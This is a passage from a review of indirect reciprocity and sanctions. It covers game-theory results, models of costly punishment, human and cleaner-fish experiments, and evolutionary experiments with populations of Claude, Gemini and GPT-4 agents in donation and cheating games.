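Tewolde and colleagues proved a more general result, which covers four arrangements for supporting cooperation. In a Nash equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own choice. If some other combination of actions in a one-shot game would give every player a higher payoff than a Nash equilibrium of that game, then each arrangement has a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the players get those higher payoffs (Theorem 1). For repetition and reputation, the chance of another round must be high enough.

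| Arrangement | What deters defection | What the proof requires |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The same partners stop cooperating | A high enough chance of further rounds |
| Reputation | Later partners stop cooperating | The same, and records that include partners' partners and so on |
| Mediation | The mediator cooperates only if everyone delegates to it | A mediator whose plan everyone knows |
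| Contract | Players who cooperate collect payments from the others | Payments that are certain to happen |

Suppose two cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets 0. A mediator can offer to cooperate for both players if both delegate their decision, and to defect for a player who delegates alone. If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and staying out earns at most 1. Under a contract, anyone who cooperates could instead collect 2 from the other player. Cooperating then earns 2 and defecting earns 1, whatever the other player does. Both arrangements work without patient players or any record of past conduct, so the cooperation they produce is not indirect reciprocity.

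Talk alone does not have this effect. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in a one-shot dilemma, defection remains the dominant action even when players can exchange non-binding messages, meaning it gives a player the highest payoff whatever the others do. Gossip can help in a repeated game because later donors may act on it.

The reputation part of the theorem rests on a strict version of standing, in which a player that loses good standing never regains it. To apply this rule, players need the full record, including whom each past partner had met and how those players had behaved. For players who see only a partner's own past actions, or only the last few rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove the weaker result that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which may depend on threats that players would not want to carry out. This weaker result applies to their experiments, because agents saw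 only the last three rounds.

The theorem also doesn't show how players would reach the good equilibrium, or how well they would do if they made mistakes. All four arrangements pass the same theoretical test, yet language-model agents cooperated far more under some than others.

### Why universal defection remains an equilibrium

Universal defection remains an equilibrium here for the same reason as in the evolutionary models, because an agent gains nothing from a good record if no donor acts on it. This holds however patient the agents are. Zhu and colleagues note that always defecting remains a subgame perfect equilibrium with public gossip. Tewolde and colleagues say the same of all four arrangements in their social dilemmas, where players can also reject any contract on offer.

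These institutions therefore make cooperation possible, but self-interest alone does not determine whether agents will reach it. Game theorists call this the problem of equilibrium selection. Some institutions may do better: Tewolde and colleagues cite work on forms of contract that rule out equilibria with low total payoffs, although these contracts can divide the gains unequally.

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, compare the resulting problem to a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag together, but a hunter who expects the other to chase hares should do the same. Similarly, an agent benefits from using reputations if enough other agents use them. The agents must also agree on what the labels mean. A population that helps agents labelled "0" and refuses those labelled "1" could cooperate just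 as well as one that does the reverse, but a population split between the two rules could not.

Anastassacos and colleagues tested whether agents could solve this problem by trial and error. Instead of language models, they used Q-learning agents, which keep a running estimate of what each action earns in each situation. Ten agents met in random pairs, saw each other's labels and chose whether to cooperate. A central system assigned the labels by stern judging, with an error rate of 0.1%. The discount factor was 0.99, far above the threshold of 0.2 for b/c = 5.

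The agents still mostly defected. At b/c = 5, they cooperated barely more than under a useless norm that labelled everyone bad, whereas evolutionary models had predicted 70–75% cooperation. Even at b/c = 10, cooperation reached only about 40%. Early in training, the agents behaved erratically, so a good label did not reliably bring help, while defecting immediately saved the cost of helping. The agents therefore learned to defect before a good reputation became useful.

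Anastassacos and colleagues then replaced some of the learners with agents that always helped good partners and refused bad ones. When these made up about 20% of the population, the others switched to cooperation and learned the same rule. They also tried rewarding agents partly for how well their strategy would do against itself. This raised cooperation, but to no more than 75%, because the agents sometimes disagreed about which label meant "good". When they combined the two methods, having 5% of the population follow the fixed rule was enough for at least 90% cooperation.

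The task was harder when the agents also had to learn how to assign labels. When fixed agents made up half the population, cooperation among the learners reached only 30%. Adding the self-directed reward raised this to 80%, and the agents usually settled on image scoring instead of stern judging.

Later work shows that learning agents can avoid this failure. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on a range of public goods games, including some in which contributing was the best choice even for a selfish player. In that setting, a sound norm increased cooperation in the social dilemmas. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, agents that began by always defecting learned to help good recipients when γq > c/b. But they had less to learn than the 2021 agents, because they were already programmed to refuse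 bad recipients.

### Refusing help or paying to punish

Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, in *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (2009), tested whether stronger sanctions make cooperation more secure. In their model, a donor could help a recipient, refuse, or give up α to make the recipient lose β. They examined 64 norms and nine action rules, and found only two kinds of rule that kept cooperation stable. Under both, donors help good recipients, and they either refuse to help bad ones or punish them.

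All players share the same opinions in this model, but with probability μ they give a donor the wrong label. A donor who acts well is therefore more likely to be labelled good than one who acts badly, by q = 1 − 2μ. Refusing to help bad recipients is stable when q > c/b, the familiar condition. If donors punish bad recipients instead, an agent with a bad label loses β as well as b. The condition then becomes q(b + β) > c, and q(b + β) must also exceed α, the payoff a donor gives up to punish, or donors would not punish.

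Punishment can therefore sustain cooperation when labels are too unreliable for refusal to work. But errors always give some cooperative agents a bad label. Refusing to help such an agent loses one donation, while punishing it loses the donation and also destroys α + β. The table shows the effect on the average joint payoff of donor and recipient per encounter, with b = 5, c = 1, α = 1 and β = 2.

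| Wrong labels | q | Donors refuse bad recipients | Donors punish bad recipients |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 0.80 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 0.40 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| 42% | 0.16 | Not stable | 1.1 |
| 45% | 0.10 | Not stable | Not stable |

Whenever refusal is stable, it gives a higher payoff than punishment. With these numbers, punishment is the better choice only if between 40% and 43% of labels are wrong. Ohtsuki and colleagues give an example with b = 2, c = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 2, where punishment is best for q between 3/7 and 1/2. For q between 1/4 and 3/7, punishment is stable but leaves the population worse off than if everyone defected. If β rises to 2.5, the range where punishment is best disappears, because harsher punishment also does more harm to agents with mistaken labels.

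A population may stay in such an equilibrium for a long time. Ohtsuki and colleagues also simulated two groups, one that refused to help bad recipients and one that punished them, and let members move to the group with the higher payoff. The more efficient norm quickly won. Competition between communities may thus help select the more efficient equilibrium, provided agents can compare payoffs and are free to leave.

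The case for refusal depends on which errors observers make. In the 2009 model, they are as likely to mistake good conduct for bad as the reverse. *Costly punishment sustains indirect reciprocity under low defection detectability* (2024) considers defection that is hard to detect. Norms with costly punishment are then the most efficient stable norms under a broad range of conditions, because a severe penalty can make up for the many defections that observers miss.

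### Who pays for enforcement

When a community accepts justified defection, refusing to help an agent harms only that agent. Under contagion or a threat that everyone will stop helping, innocent members also lose.

With costly punishment, the punisher loses α first. Second-order free riders would rather leave punishing to others, but under the norms that Ohtsuki and colleagues found to be stable, a donor that refuses to help a bad recipient without punishing it gets a bad reputation itself. Punishing is worthwhile because it protects the donor from losing help and being punished later.

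Someone also has to observe and judge behavior, which takes time and effort that most models omit. *Indirect reciprocity can overcome free-rider problems on costly moral assessment* points out that agents that use reputations without contributing to this work have an advantage over those that do it, and can erode cooperation just as second-order free riders do. It proposes a remedy adapted from pool punishment, in which members contribute to enforcement in advance, making it easy to identify anyone who has not contributed.

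Communities can also leave enforcement to specialists. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2015), in *Sustaining Cooperation*, compare community enforcement with direct punishment by specialists. Specialists spare ordinary members the work, but they need pay and a reason to punish the right agents. Mediators and contracts raise the same problem. Tewolde and colleagues assume in their proof that the mediator follows its published plan and that payments under a contract always go through, at no cost to the players. On a real platform, an operator would have to provide these guarantees and recover the expense from its users.

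## Experiments with people and animals

*Cooperation through image scoring in humans* (Wedekind and Milinski, 2000) describes the first laboratory test of indirect reciprocity, with eight groups of ten Swiss students. A donor could give up 2 francs so that the recipient got 4. Everyone played under a pseudonym, six times as donor and six times as recipient, and donors saw all of the recipient's earlier choices before deciding. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) reports that in seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average image score than those who got nothing. Students who rarely gave money gave it only to players with very high scores.

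So people do treat good and bad records differently, but the experiment had no comparison group without records.

### Giving with and without a record

*Cooperation among strangers with limited information about reputation* (Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels, 2005) included such a group. Its 192 students at Penn State University played 14 rounds and knew that they would never meet the same partner twice. Donors chose whether to give up a sum of money so that the recipient got $1.25. The sum was $0.25 for half of the students and $0.75 for the rest, so b/c was 5 or about 1.7. Some donors knew nothing about the recipient. Others knew whether the recipient had given on their last turn as donor (first-order information). The rest also knew whether the person the recipient had helped or refused on that turn was a giver (second-order information).

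With no information, students gave 75% of the time when the cost of giving was low and 19% when it was high. First-order information raised giving at the high cost but made no clear difference at the low cost. Bolton and colleagues suggest that when the cost is low, people may follow a norm of giving regardless of what the recipient has done. Second-order information raised giving at both costs.

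Donors who could see a record gave to 71% of recipients who had given last time and to 37% of those who had kept the money. Their own experience mattered about as much. Students who had received a gift on their last turn as recipient gave 71% of the time, compared with 33% for the others, a pattern called upstream reciprocity.

Reputation repaid most of the cost of giving, but not all of it. With first-order information, recipients who had given got help 60% of the time, and those who had kept the money got it 39% of the time. With second-order information, the figures were 80% and 35%. At $1.25 a gift, the first gap is worth about 27 cents and the second about 56 cents. Both exceed the low cost of giving but not the high one, though the comparison is rough because the gaps are averages over both costs. Using total earnings, Bolton and colleagues found that each additional gift left a student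 about 9 cents worse off on average, compared with 50 cents if nothing had come back. Some of the giving must therefore have had other motives. The students still earned 2.65 times as much on average as they would have if nobody had given.

### Whether people excuse a justified refusal

Theory favours norms that excuse a donor for refusing a defector, and in 2001 Milinski and colleagues tested whether people use one such norm, standing. Each of their 23 groups had six ordinary players and a seventh whom the experimenters had secretly told to refuse every time. Under standing, donors who refused this player should have kept their good name. But the others refused those donors almost as often as image scoring predicts, and much more often than standing predicts. The donors seem to have expected this, because they made up for refusing the defector by refusing other players less often. Telling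 players about the recipient's earlier partners had no obvious effect.

Milinski attributes this to the second-order information that standing requires. The players had no stored labels, and one missing link in the chain of earlier refusals makes a player's standing uncertain. An image score of +15, by contrast, is still good if a few acts are missing.

Bolton and colleagues found more sensitivity to context, though mainly in how donors judged help. When giving cost little, donors gave to 91% of recipients who had helped a giver and 66% of those who had helped someone who kept the money. When it cost more, the figures were 80% and 49%. Both differences narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level. Donors also gave somewhat more often to recipients whose refusals were justified, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

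In *Reputation-based cooperation*, Swakman, Molleman and colleagues (2016) made the context of a recipient's past decisions much easier to use. In their experiment, 160 people played 100 rounds in groups of ten. A donor who gave lost 200 points, and the recipient gained 250. Donors saw the recipient's last three decisions, and in most groups they could click on one of them to see the record that the recipient had seen when making it. In some of these groups clicking was free, and in others donors lost 5 points each time.

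Many donors wanted to know why a recipient had refused someone. Refusals were the subject of 62.5% of requests for information when it was free and 87.5% when it cost points. Donors then helped recipients who had refused a defector and tended to turn away those who had refused a cooperator. The most common strategy, however, was to ignore context. People who followed it helped 4% of recipients whose displayed record was three refusals and 81% of those whose record was three acts of help. A substantial minority responded to context, and nearly all of them excused justified refusals, as in the standing strategy. Only one person responded significantly to whom the recipient had helped, as in stern judging.

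A short record of acts is therefore enough to make people discriminate. Some people discriminate more accurately when they can easily get context, but its effect on total cooperation is less certain. Helping averaged 60% with free context, 51% with paid context and 48% without any, and these differences were not statistically significant. The mixture of strategies is also a problem for models that assume everyone uses the same norm, because real observers would disagree even if they all saw the same acts.

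### Gossip in place of a record

In *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007) asked 14 groups of nine students to write short comments about each other's conduct. Cooperative players got more positive comments, and people who read those comments gave more to the players described, so gossip could convey a player's reputation to people who had not seen how that player behaved.

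Gossip could also override what people had seen. According to Live Science's *Study: Gossip Trumps Truth* (2007), students helped 62% of the time when they saw only the recipient's record. A positive comment raised this to 75% and a negative one lowered it to 50%, although the comments contained no new information. Students even acted on comments by someone whom other gossip described as a miser.

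More comments reduce this problem. Sommerfeld, Krambeck and Milinski (2008), in *Multiple gossip statements and their effect on reputation and trustworthiness*, showed 132 students a recipient's six past decisions, one comment about the recipient, or three comments by different writers. Trend lines fitted to the results imply that donors who saw the decisions helped 37% of recipients who had given once and 80% of those who had given every time. With one comment, the figures were 26% and 75%. With three, they were 16% and 84%, so donors discriminated more sharply than when they saw the decisions themselves. In further rounds with comments that the experimenters had chosen, donors followed the majority, so one false comment among several would do little harm.

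The writers in the 2008 experiment commented only on people they never played with, so they had little to gain by lying. That may be essential, judging by the finding in the title of a later paper, *Gossip promotes cooperation only when it is pro-socially motivated*.

### Names and public sign-up sheets

Milinski describes a series of experiments that varied whether a player's actions could affect their later dealings with others. In one, groups of six alternated between a public goods game and a donation game under the same pseudonyms. Players who had not contributed to the common fund got less help in the next donation round, and contributions stayed at their high starting level. After round 16, the experimenters told some groups that only public goods rounds would follow, and contributions in those groups collapsed.

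Semmann and colleagues then gave each player two names, only one of which carried over from the public goods game into the donation game. Players always knew which name they were using, and they contributed much more under the one that carried over. In another experiment, players could give money to the children's charity UNICEF, which did nothing for the group. Other players rewarded donors, and people gave far less when donations were private. Refusing help was the only sanction in these games, and it sustained contributions as long as players expected others to know later how they had behaved.

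Visibility also matters outside the laboratory. In *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, Yoeli and colleagues (2013) worked with a California electricity company to recruit residents to a scheme to prevent blackouts. In a trial with 2,413 people, some residents signed up on a shared sheet with their name and flat number, while others used an anonymous code. Visible names tripled participation, an effect more than four times that of the $25 payment the company had offered before.

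The sign-up sheets show that people cooperate more when others can see them, but the trial did not measure whether neighbours later treated those who signed up any better. *Helping in humans and other animals* raises this objection to a key paper on indirect reciprocity in the real world, arguing that concern for reputation is only half of the mechanism and that others must also voluntarily reward people of good reputation. Van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016), in *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, tested whether such rewards occur on a website whose members offer each other free services. They sent a large number of requests from profiles that differed only in their history of serving others, and members were more likely to grant requests from profiles with a history of service. Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured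 economic games*, have since looked for both direct and indirect reciprocity on a larger scale, using 53,876 ratings and transfers among 496 people in four rural Colombian communities.

### Cleaner fish and their clients

The best-known animal case is the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger "client" fish. It prefers to eat the client's mucus, which harms the client, so it cooperates by eating parasites instead. In *Image scoring and cooperation in a cleaner fish mutualism* (2006), Bshary and Grutter let clients watch cleaners before approaching them. Clients spent more time near a cleaner they had seen cooperating than near one whose behaviour they did not know. In a second experiment, cleaners learned to feed more cooperatively when their behaviour towards one client affected their access to another.

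Cleaner fish meet part of the definition of indirect reciprocity, because a cleaner gives up a better meal and gains from third parties that saw it do so. But a client chooses a cooperative cleaner out of immediate self-interest, to lose its parasites, and sacrifices nothing to reward the cleaner. *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* calls the use of reputations to select partners "reputation-based partner selection" and distinguishes it from indirect reciprocity, in which the third party helps. On the strict definition used here, the cleaner fish are an example of partner selection.

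Cleaner fish show that being watched can improve behaviour without language or moral judgment. Onlookers need only see the act and be free to go elsewhere. Milinski cites Bshary's suggestion that some cleaners exploit this by changing how they behave in front of watching clients to deceive them. Clients cannot warn each other, since gossip is unique to humans.

### Moving to a group with sanctions

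In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested whether people would choose to play under enforcement. In each of 30 rounds, the 12 members of a group decided whether to play a public goods game with sanctions or without. They then received 20 units and chose how many to contribute to a common fund for their version of the game. The experimenters multiplied each fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among that version's players. Everyone then got another 20 units, which players in the version with sanctions could spend to change each other's earnings. Each unit spent either added one unit to another player's earnings or removed three. Before choosing again, players saw the average contributions and earnings in both versions.

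Most people avoided the version with sanctions at first, but by the last round 93% had chosen it. They contributed 19.3 of their 20 units on average, compared with 3.2 in the version without sanctions. The original experiment had only 84 participants, all in one laboratory. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues repeated it with 1,008 people in seven European countries (*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*). The table shows the last round.

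| Laboratory | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Contribution without | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Bologna | 81% | 16.1 | 3.0 | 48.0 | 41.8 |
| Nuremberg | 88% | 18.9 | 3.4 | 50.6 | 42.0 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Utrecht | 92% | 18.2 | 2.1 | 49.1 | 41.3 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 1.3 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
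| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 2.4 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 | 50.1 | 41.2 |

Five of the seven laboratories met all the criteria that Lo Iacono and colleagues had set in advance. In Oxford and Warsaw, players under sanctions contributed far more, but their earnings were not significantly higher. Under the payoff rule, a player earns 40 units if nobody contributes and 52 if everyone contributes everything, so each unit of average contribution adds 0.6. Warsaw's contributions should therefore have produced earnings of about 50.8. Actual earnings were 5 units lower because of punishment, since rewards only move units from one player to another. The same calculation for the original experiment gives a loss of only 0.2, because by then the threat of punishment alone was almost enough to sustain contributions.

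The cooperation in this experiment was not indirect reciprocity, because the program listed players in a new random order each round and nobody could build a personal reputation. Enforcement worked because players could see the current round's contributions and respond at once. The freedom to move also mattered, since people who disliked sanctions could stay away until they compared earnings and changed their minds.

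### Punishment where reputation already works

Rockenbach and Milinski, also in 2006, offered people both reputation and punishment. The Max Planck Society's *When reputation matters, punishment may be reduced to the extreme cases* (2006) describes how students in groups of eight played 20 rounds of a public goods game. In one treatment, they chose each round between a version with only reputation building and a version that also allowed punishment. In the other, they chose between punishment alone and neither mechanism.

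In both treatments, about 70% of players initially chose the version without punishment. When both versions had reputation, players increasingly moved to the one that also had punishment, although they could have relied on reputation at no cost. Contributions were highest in that version. Players there punished about two thirds less than where punishment was the only mechanism, but they punished the remaining free riders more severely.

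In *Gossip Versus Punishment*, Wu, Balliet and Van Lange (2016) found less benefit from punishment. They recruited 265 people online for a four-round public goods game and assigned each to one of four conditions: gossip, punishment, both or neither. Gossip meant sending a free note about a group member to that person's future partners. Punishment meant paying 1 point to remove 3 from the person punished.

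The option to gossip raised contributions from 6.4 to 7.4 points per round, a difference of borderline statistical significance, and increased total earnings from 55.9 to 64.3. The option to punish had no significant overall effect on contributions and reduced earnings from 65.0 to 55.2. Participants who could do both earned about 13 points more than those who could only punish, but no more than those who could only gossip. In a later game without gossip or punishment, participants who had been able to gossip trusted their partners with more money and returned a larger share of what they received.

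The length of the games may explain much of the disagreement. Wu and colleagues saw signs that punishment was raising contributions in rounds three and four, the last two of their game. Gürerk and colleagues ran their game for 30 rounds, long enough for players to learn that free riding lowered their earnings and for punishers to no longer need to pay to punish. The experiments also differed in that Wu's participants could not choose their group. When a reputation system already works among people, punishment thus seems to add a threat against the few who ignore their reputation, and this threat is worth having if players seldom need to carry it out.

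Milinski reports that rewarding others improves a player's reputation, but punishing them leaves it unchanged, even when the punishment is justified. Punishers therefore bear a cost that second-order free riders avoid, unless people also think worse of those who fail to punish, as in Ohtsuki and colleagues' model.

### What people bring to the laboratory

People come to experiments with norms they already hold. When giving was cheap, students gave 75% of the time to strangers they knew nothing about. They also cooperated when they knew how many rounds the game would last, although purely selfish players who reasoned back from the last round would never start cooperating. In 10 of Bolton and colleagues' 12 sessions, giving was lowest in the final round, so students noticed the end approaching. Bolton and colleagues attribute the earlier cooperation to people's limited ability to reason backwards.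 A language model may have learned similar norms from human writing, but it may also carry out the backward reasoning that most people don't.

People also care about being seen, perhaps without calculating what they will gain. Milinski considers this concern partly hard-wired and cites experiments in which a picture of eyes made people more generous. But two later meta-analyses by Northover and colleagues (2017) found that artificial eyes do not increase generosity. The evidence that real observers do so is much stronger. An agent instructed to maximise its own reward has a reason to care about observers only if it works out that they will affect its later payoffs.

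Finally, people have lasting identities. Experimenters had to hide them with pseudonyms, partitions between computers and anonymous payment, so that students would not reward or punish each other after the session. With language-model agents, the experimenter has to create an identity by attaching the same name and record to each new call to the model.

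## Experiments with evolving populations of language-model agents

In December 2024, Vallinder and Hughes published the first experiment on whether indirect reciprocity can evolve among language-model agents. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since replaced with much stronger models.

Each population had 12 agents running on the same model. An agent started with 10 units and played 12 rounds, alternating between donor and recipient. Donors chose how many units to give up, and recipients received twice that number. The prompt gave each agent the goal of having as many units as possible after the final round but did not state the number of rounds, so Zhu and colleagues' objection about a known last round is weaker than it first appears.

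After the game, the richer half of the population survived. Six new agents replaced the rest, and each wrote its own strategy after reading the survivors' strategies and scores. All 12 agents then played a new game, starting with 10 units each, and this continued for ten generations in total. Recipients in the last round end up richer than donors, so Vallinder and Hughes ran two games per generation, with each agent finishing once in each role. They ranked agents by their average score across the two games. They compare the process to users dropping an AI assistant that does worse than other people's.

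Before giving, a donor saw a "trace" of up to three linked acts: what share of its wealth the recipient, A, gave to B in the previous round, what share B gave to C in the round before that, and what share C gave in the round before that. Vallinder and Hughes chose this as the least information that would let agents recognise a justified refusal. In informal trials, the models could not use full histories.

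### Different outcomes from the same rules

Vallinder and Hughes ran each model five times. Average wealth rose over the generations for Claude, fell slightly in all five GPT-4o runs, and showed no reliable trend for Gemini. In several Gemini populations, cooperation increased for a while and then collapsed.

Cooperation among Claude agents grew in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation agents gave 50%, 53% and 54% of their wealth on average. In the two runs that failed, they gave 44% and 47%. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a population that starts below some threshold will end up in mutual defection. This would fit the evolutionary models, in which discriminators need to be common enough at the start, but five runs are weak evidence for it. Even if early generosity made no difference, the two failures would be the two least generous runs one time in ten.

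Strategies became more complicated over time, especially Claude's. One first-generation Claude agent planned to start by donating 40% and then give the average of the three donations in the trace. A tenth-generation Claude agent started at 62%, then used a weighted average with 76% of the weight on the recipient's own donation, added 19 percentage points and capped the result at 89%. It had a separate, harsher rule for recipients who had given less than 24%. GPT-4o's starting donations fell instead, from 20% for one first-generation agent to 6% for one in the tenth generation.

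Changing the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 or 3 did not change this pattern. Cutting the trace to a single act made cooperation grow less among Claude agents and eliminated the gains among Gemini agents.

### Why wealth exaggerates the differences

Vallinder and Hughes measured cooperation by average wealth at the end of the game. In the standard donation game, each act of help adds the same amount to the total payoff. In their version, donors give a share of their wealth, so gains compound.

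Suppose everyone gives the same fraction d. A donor with wealth D keeps (1 − d)D, and the recipient gains 2dD. The two then swap roles. If wealth grows by a factor r each round, r must satisfy r² = 2dr + (1 − d), so

r = d + √(d² − d + 1).

The factor is 1.37 when everyone gives 50% and 1.47 when everyone gives 60%. Over 12 rounds, that small difference makes final wealth about 2.4 times as large.

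| Share that every donor gives | Average final wealth |
|---:|---:|
| 0% | 10 |
| 20% | 37 |
| 40% | 172 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 60% | 931 |
| 80% | 5,413 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

The comparison between models makes their behaviour look more different than it was. Vallinder and Hughes plotted Claude's runs on a scale up to about 6,000 units, Gemini's on one up to 600 and GPT-4o's on one up to 40. Populations would reach those levels by donating 81%, 55% and 21% respectively. Claude's scale is 150 times GPT-4o's, but the corresponding donation rate is less than four times as high.

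Averaging over runs adds to the distortion. If donors gave 70% in three runs and 20% in the other two, the average donation would be 50%, but average wealth would be about 1,360, which a uniform population would reach only by giving 64%. One very successful run can therefore dominate a model's average. When giving is low, even a large relative change in it has little effect on wealth. Halving donations from 20% to 10% lowers the population's wealth by only 18 units. The average share given would be a better measure of cooperation, and Vallinder and Hughes report it for the best run of each model. It rose by 4.35% per generation for Claude and 1.23% for Gemini, and fell by 1.65% for GPT-4o.

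### A gain from punishment that hardly anyone used

In another version of the game, donors could also pay to reduce the recipient's wealth. Claude populations became richer on average than without this option, and more of their runs showed substantial growth. GPT-4o populations changed little, and Gemini populations became much poorer.

Gemini agents used the punishment option in 14.29% of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65% and Claude agents in 0.06%. Twelve agents form six pairs per round, which makes 72 encounters per game, 144 per generation and 7,200 over five runs of ten generations. If the percentages cover all of these encounters, Gemini agents punished about 1,030 times, GPT-4o agents about 120 times and Claude agents four times. If they cover just one game per generation, Claude agents punished twice.

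The threat of punishment might have made Claude populations richer. Punishment itself can hardly have done so by disciplining defectors, because agents used it only four times in 50 generations. The prompt for this version included the warning that "others may punish you too", so each donor had a reason to be generous even if nobody had ever punished anyone. In Gürerk and colleagues' experiment, people also contributed almost everything once punishment had become rare, but they had already seen others punish.

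The extra text might also have made agents think about fairness, whether or not they feared punishment. Or the gain might be due to chance, since Claude's runs varied widely in both versions and compounding turns a slightly more generous start into a large difference in wealth. An experimenter could separate the effect of the text from fear of punishment by mentioning punishment in the prompt but making clear that nobody can use it. More runs would test whether the gain was due to chance.

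Gemini's losses are easier to explain. The punisher and its target both lose units they could have given away or multiplied later, so early punishments reduce a population's total by much more than the units they remove.

### Whether Claude's cooperation was indirect reciprocity

Helping counts as indirect reciprocity only if direct reciprocity cannot explain it, donors treat recipients with good records differently from those with bad ones, and this difference makes helping worthwhile.

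Vallinder and Hughes state that they never paired an agent with a former partner, but this is impossible over 12 rounds. Because roles alternated, six agents always gave in odd rounds and the other six in even rounds, which left each agent with only six possible partners. Direct reciprocity is still an unlikely explanation for the donations, because donors had no memory of earlier encounters and could learn how a recipient had treated them only if their own name appeared in the trace. Upstream reciprocity is also unlikely, because the prompt showed a donor its total wealth but not the latest gift it had received.

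There is reasonable evidence that agents took the recipient's record into account. Their written strategies treat generous and stingy recipients differently, and shortening the trace of past behavior changed the results. But Vallinder and Hughes did not repeat individual decisions with only the recipient's record changed, so they did not measure how strongly agents discriminated in practice.

The two Claude strategies described above, which come from randomly selected agents, suggest how the third condition could have come to hold. If everyone follows the early strategy and averages the three donations in the trace, an agent that gives one percentage point more receives only a third of a point more in the next round. The program doubles gifts, so each unit given brings back two thirds of a unit from a donor of equal wealth. Allowing for the growth of wealth between rounds raises this to about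 0.9 units, so the early strategy favors generous agents too weakly for them to gain by giving more.

The later strategy discriminates enough to make giving worthwhile. If everyone else gives the maximum of 89%, an agent that gives nothing receives 25% of the next donor's wealth, while one that gives 64% receives the full 89%. Giving 64 percentage points more brings 64 points more in return, which the program doubles, so the agent gets back at least two units for each one it gives. This calculation assumes that agents followed their written strategies and omits some small adjustments.

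However, the later strategy does not excuse justified refusals. Suppose A gave 30% to B, and C had given 50%. Simple standing would excuse A's low donation if B had given nothing, but count it against A if B had given 80%. Claude's formula does the reverse, giving A 44% in the first case and 60% in the second, because B's generosity counts in A's favour regardless of how A responded to it. Another tenth-generation Claude strategy included a bonus when donations rose along the chain, which gives A some credit for being more generous than B.

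Vallinder and Hughes offer two explanations for why the shorter trace reduced cooperation. The extra acts in the longer trace may allow more complex norms, or they may show donors how generous the population is. The formula fits the second explanation better. The result is good evidence that Claude and Gemini agents used the additional information, but not that they used it to tell justified refusals from unjustified ones.

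### Selection or rewriting

The third condition also implies that generous agents should do better than stingy ones. In six of the ten generations in Claude's best run, the agents that survived had been more generous than those that didn't. This happened in only two generations of GPT-4o's best run. Vallinder and Hughes call Claude's advantage weak, and six out of ten is not far from what chance would produce.

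New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Donations among Claude agents could therefore have risen because Claude tends to make advice more generous when it rewrites it, even if generosity did not help agents survive. Biologists would call this a mutation bias. An experimenter could test for it by choosing survivors at random and seeing whether donations still rise.

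Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) cite this gap in the earlier study and include such a control in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They gave 20 agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a new arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In one market, agents that gave too many wrong answers went bankrupt, and reworded copies of successful agents' prompts replaced theirs. In the control, the program removed two agents at random each round and copied the prompts of randomly chosen agents.

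Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in the market that penalised errors. In the control it rose from 38% to 67%, although the prompts of accurate agents had no advantage there. The runs varied too much for this second rise to be statistically significant, but it was about half as large as the first. Final accuracy was significantly higher in the market than in the control, so selection did have an effect. The task did not involve cooperation, but the control shows how large a trend could appear without selection. Vallinder and Hughes had no comparable baseline.

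### Agents that punished the punishers

In Vallinder and Hughes's game, agents could enforce cooperation by giving less. *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language* (Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami, 2024) instead studies enforcement by punishment. It adapts a game by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who argued in 1986 that a norm may need a "metanorm" to survive. Under a metanorm, people also punish second-order free riders, who fail to punish cheats.

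Seven GPT-4 agents each took a test honestly for about 50 points or cheated for about 30 more. The program then revealed who had cheated, and the agents took turns discussing the results. During the discussion, an agent could give up 20 points to take 90 from another, enough to cancel the gains from three acts of cheating. The prompt set each agent's "boldness" and "vengefulness" on a seven-point scale.

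Agents punished most in groups where both traits were high. Horiguchi and colleagues ran such groups ten times and conclude that the discussions produced metanorms, which their abstract describes as norms for punishing agents that do not punish cheating. The cases they report do not fit that description. In two runs where nearly everyone cheated, agents punished those who had punished a cheat, because they judged that the punishment had disrupted order. In two others, an honest agent punished a cheat and another cheat retaliated. The agents' written reasoning suggested that they were protecting others who used the same strategy.

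These agents did develop rules about when punishment was acceptable, but the rules protected cheating. This agrees with Boyd and Richerson's 1992 result, cited in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026), that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whatever its other consequences. Effective enforcement is therefore not enough for cooperation, because agents also need to direct it at uncooperative conduct.

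Horiguchi and colleagues then let the traits evolve for 40 generations. The two highest scorers each left two copies, the middle three each left one, and the bottom two left none. Punishment first increased and then declined, and both traits settled around intermediate levels. In a final experiment, the traits were short descriptions of a personality, which GPT-4 reworded between generations. The same rules led to very different outcomes, as they had with Claude in the donation game. Cheats soon disappeared in two of the five trials, while cheating remained common in another.

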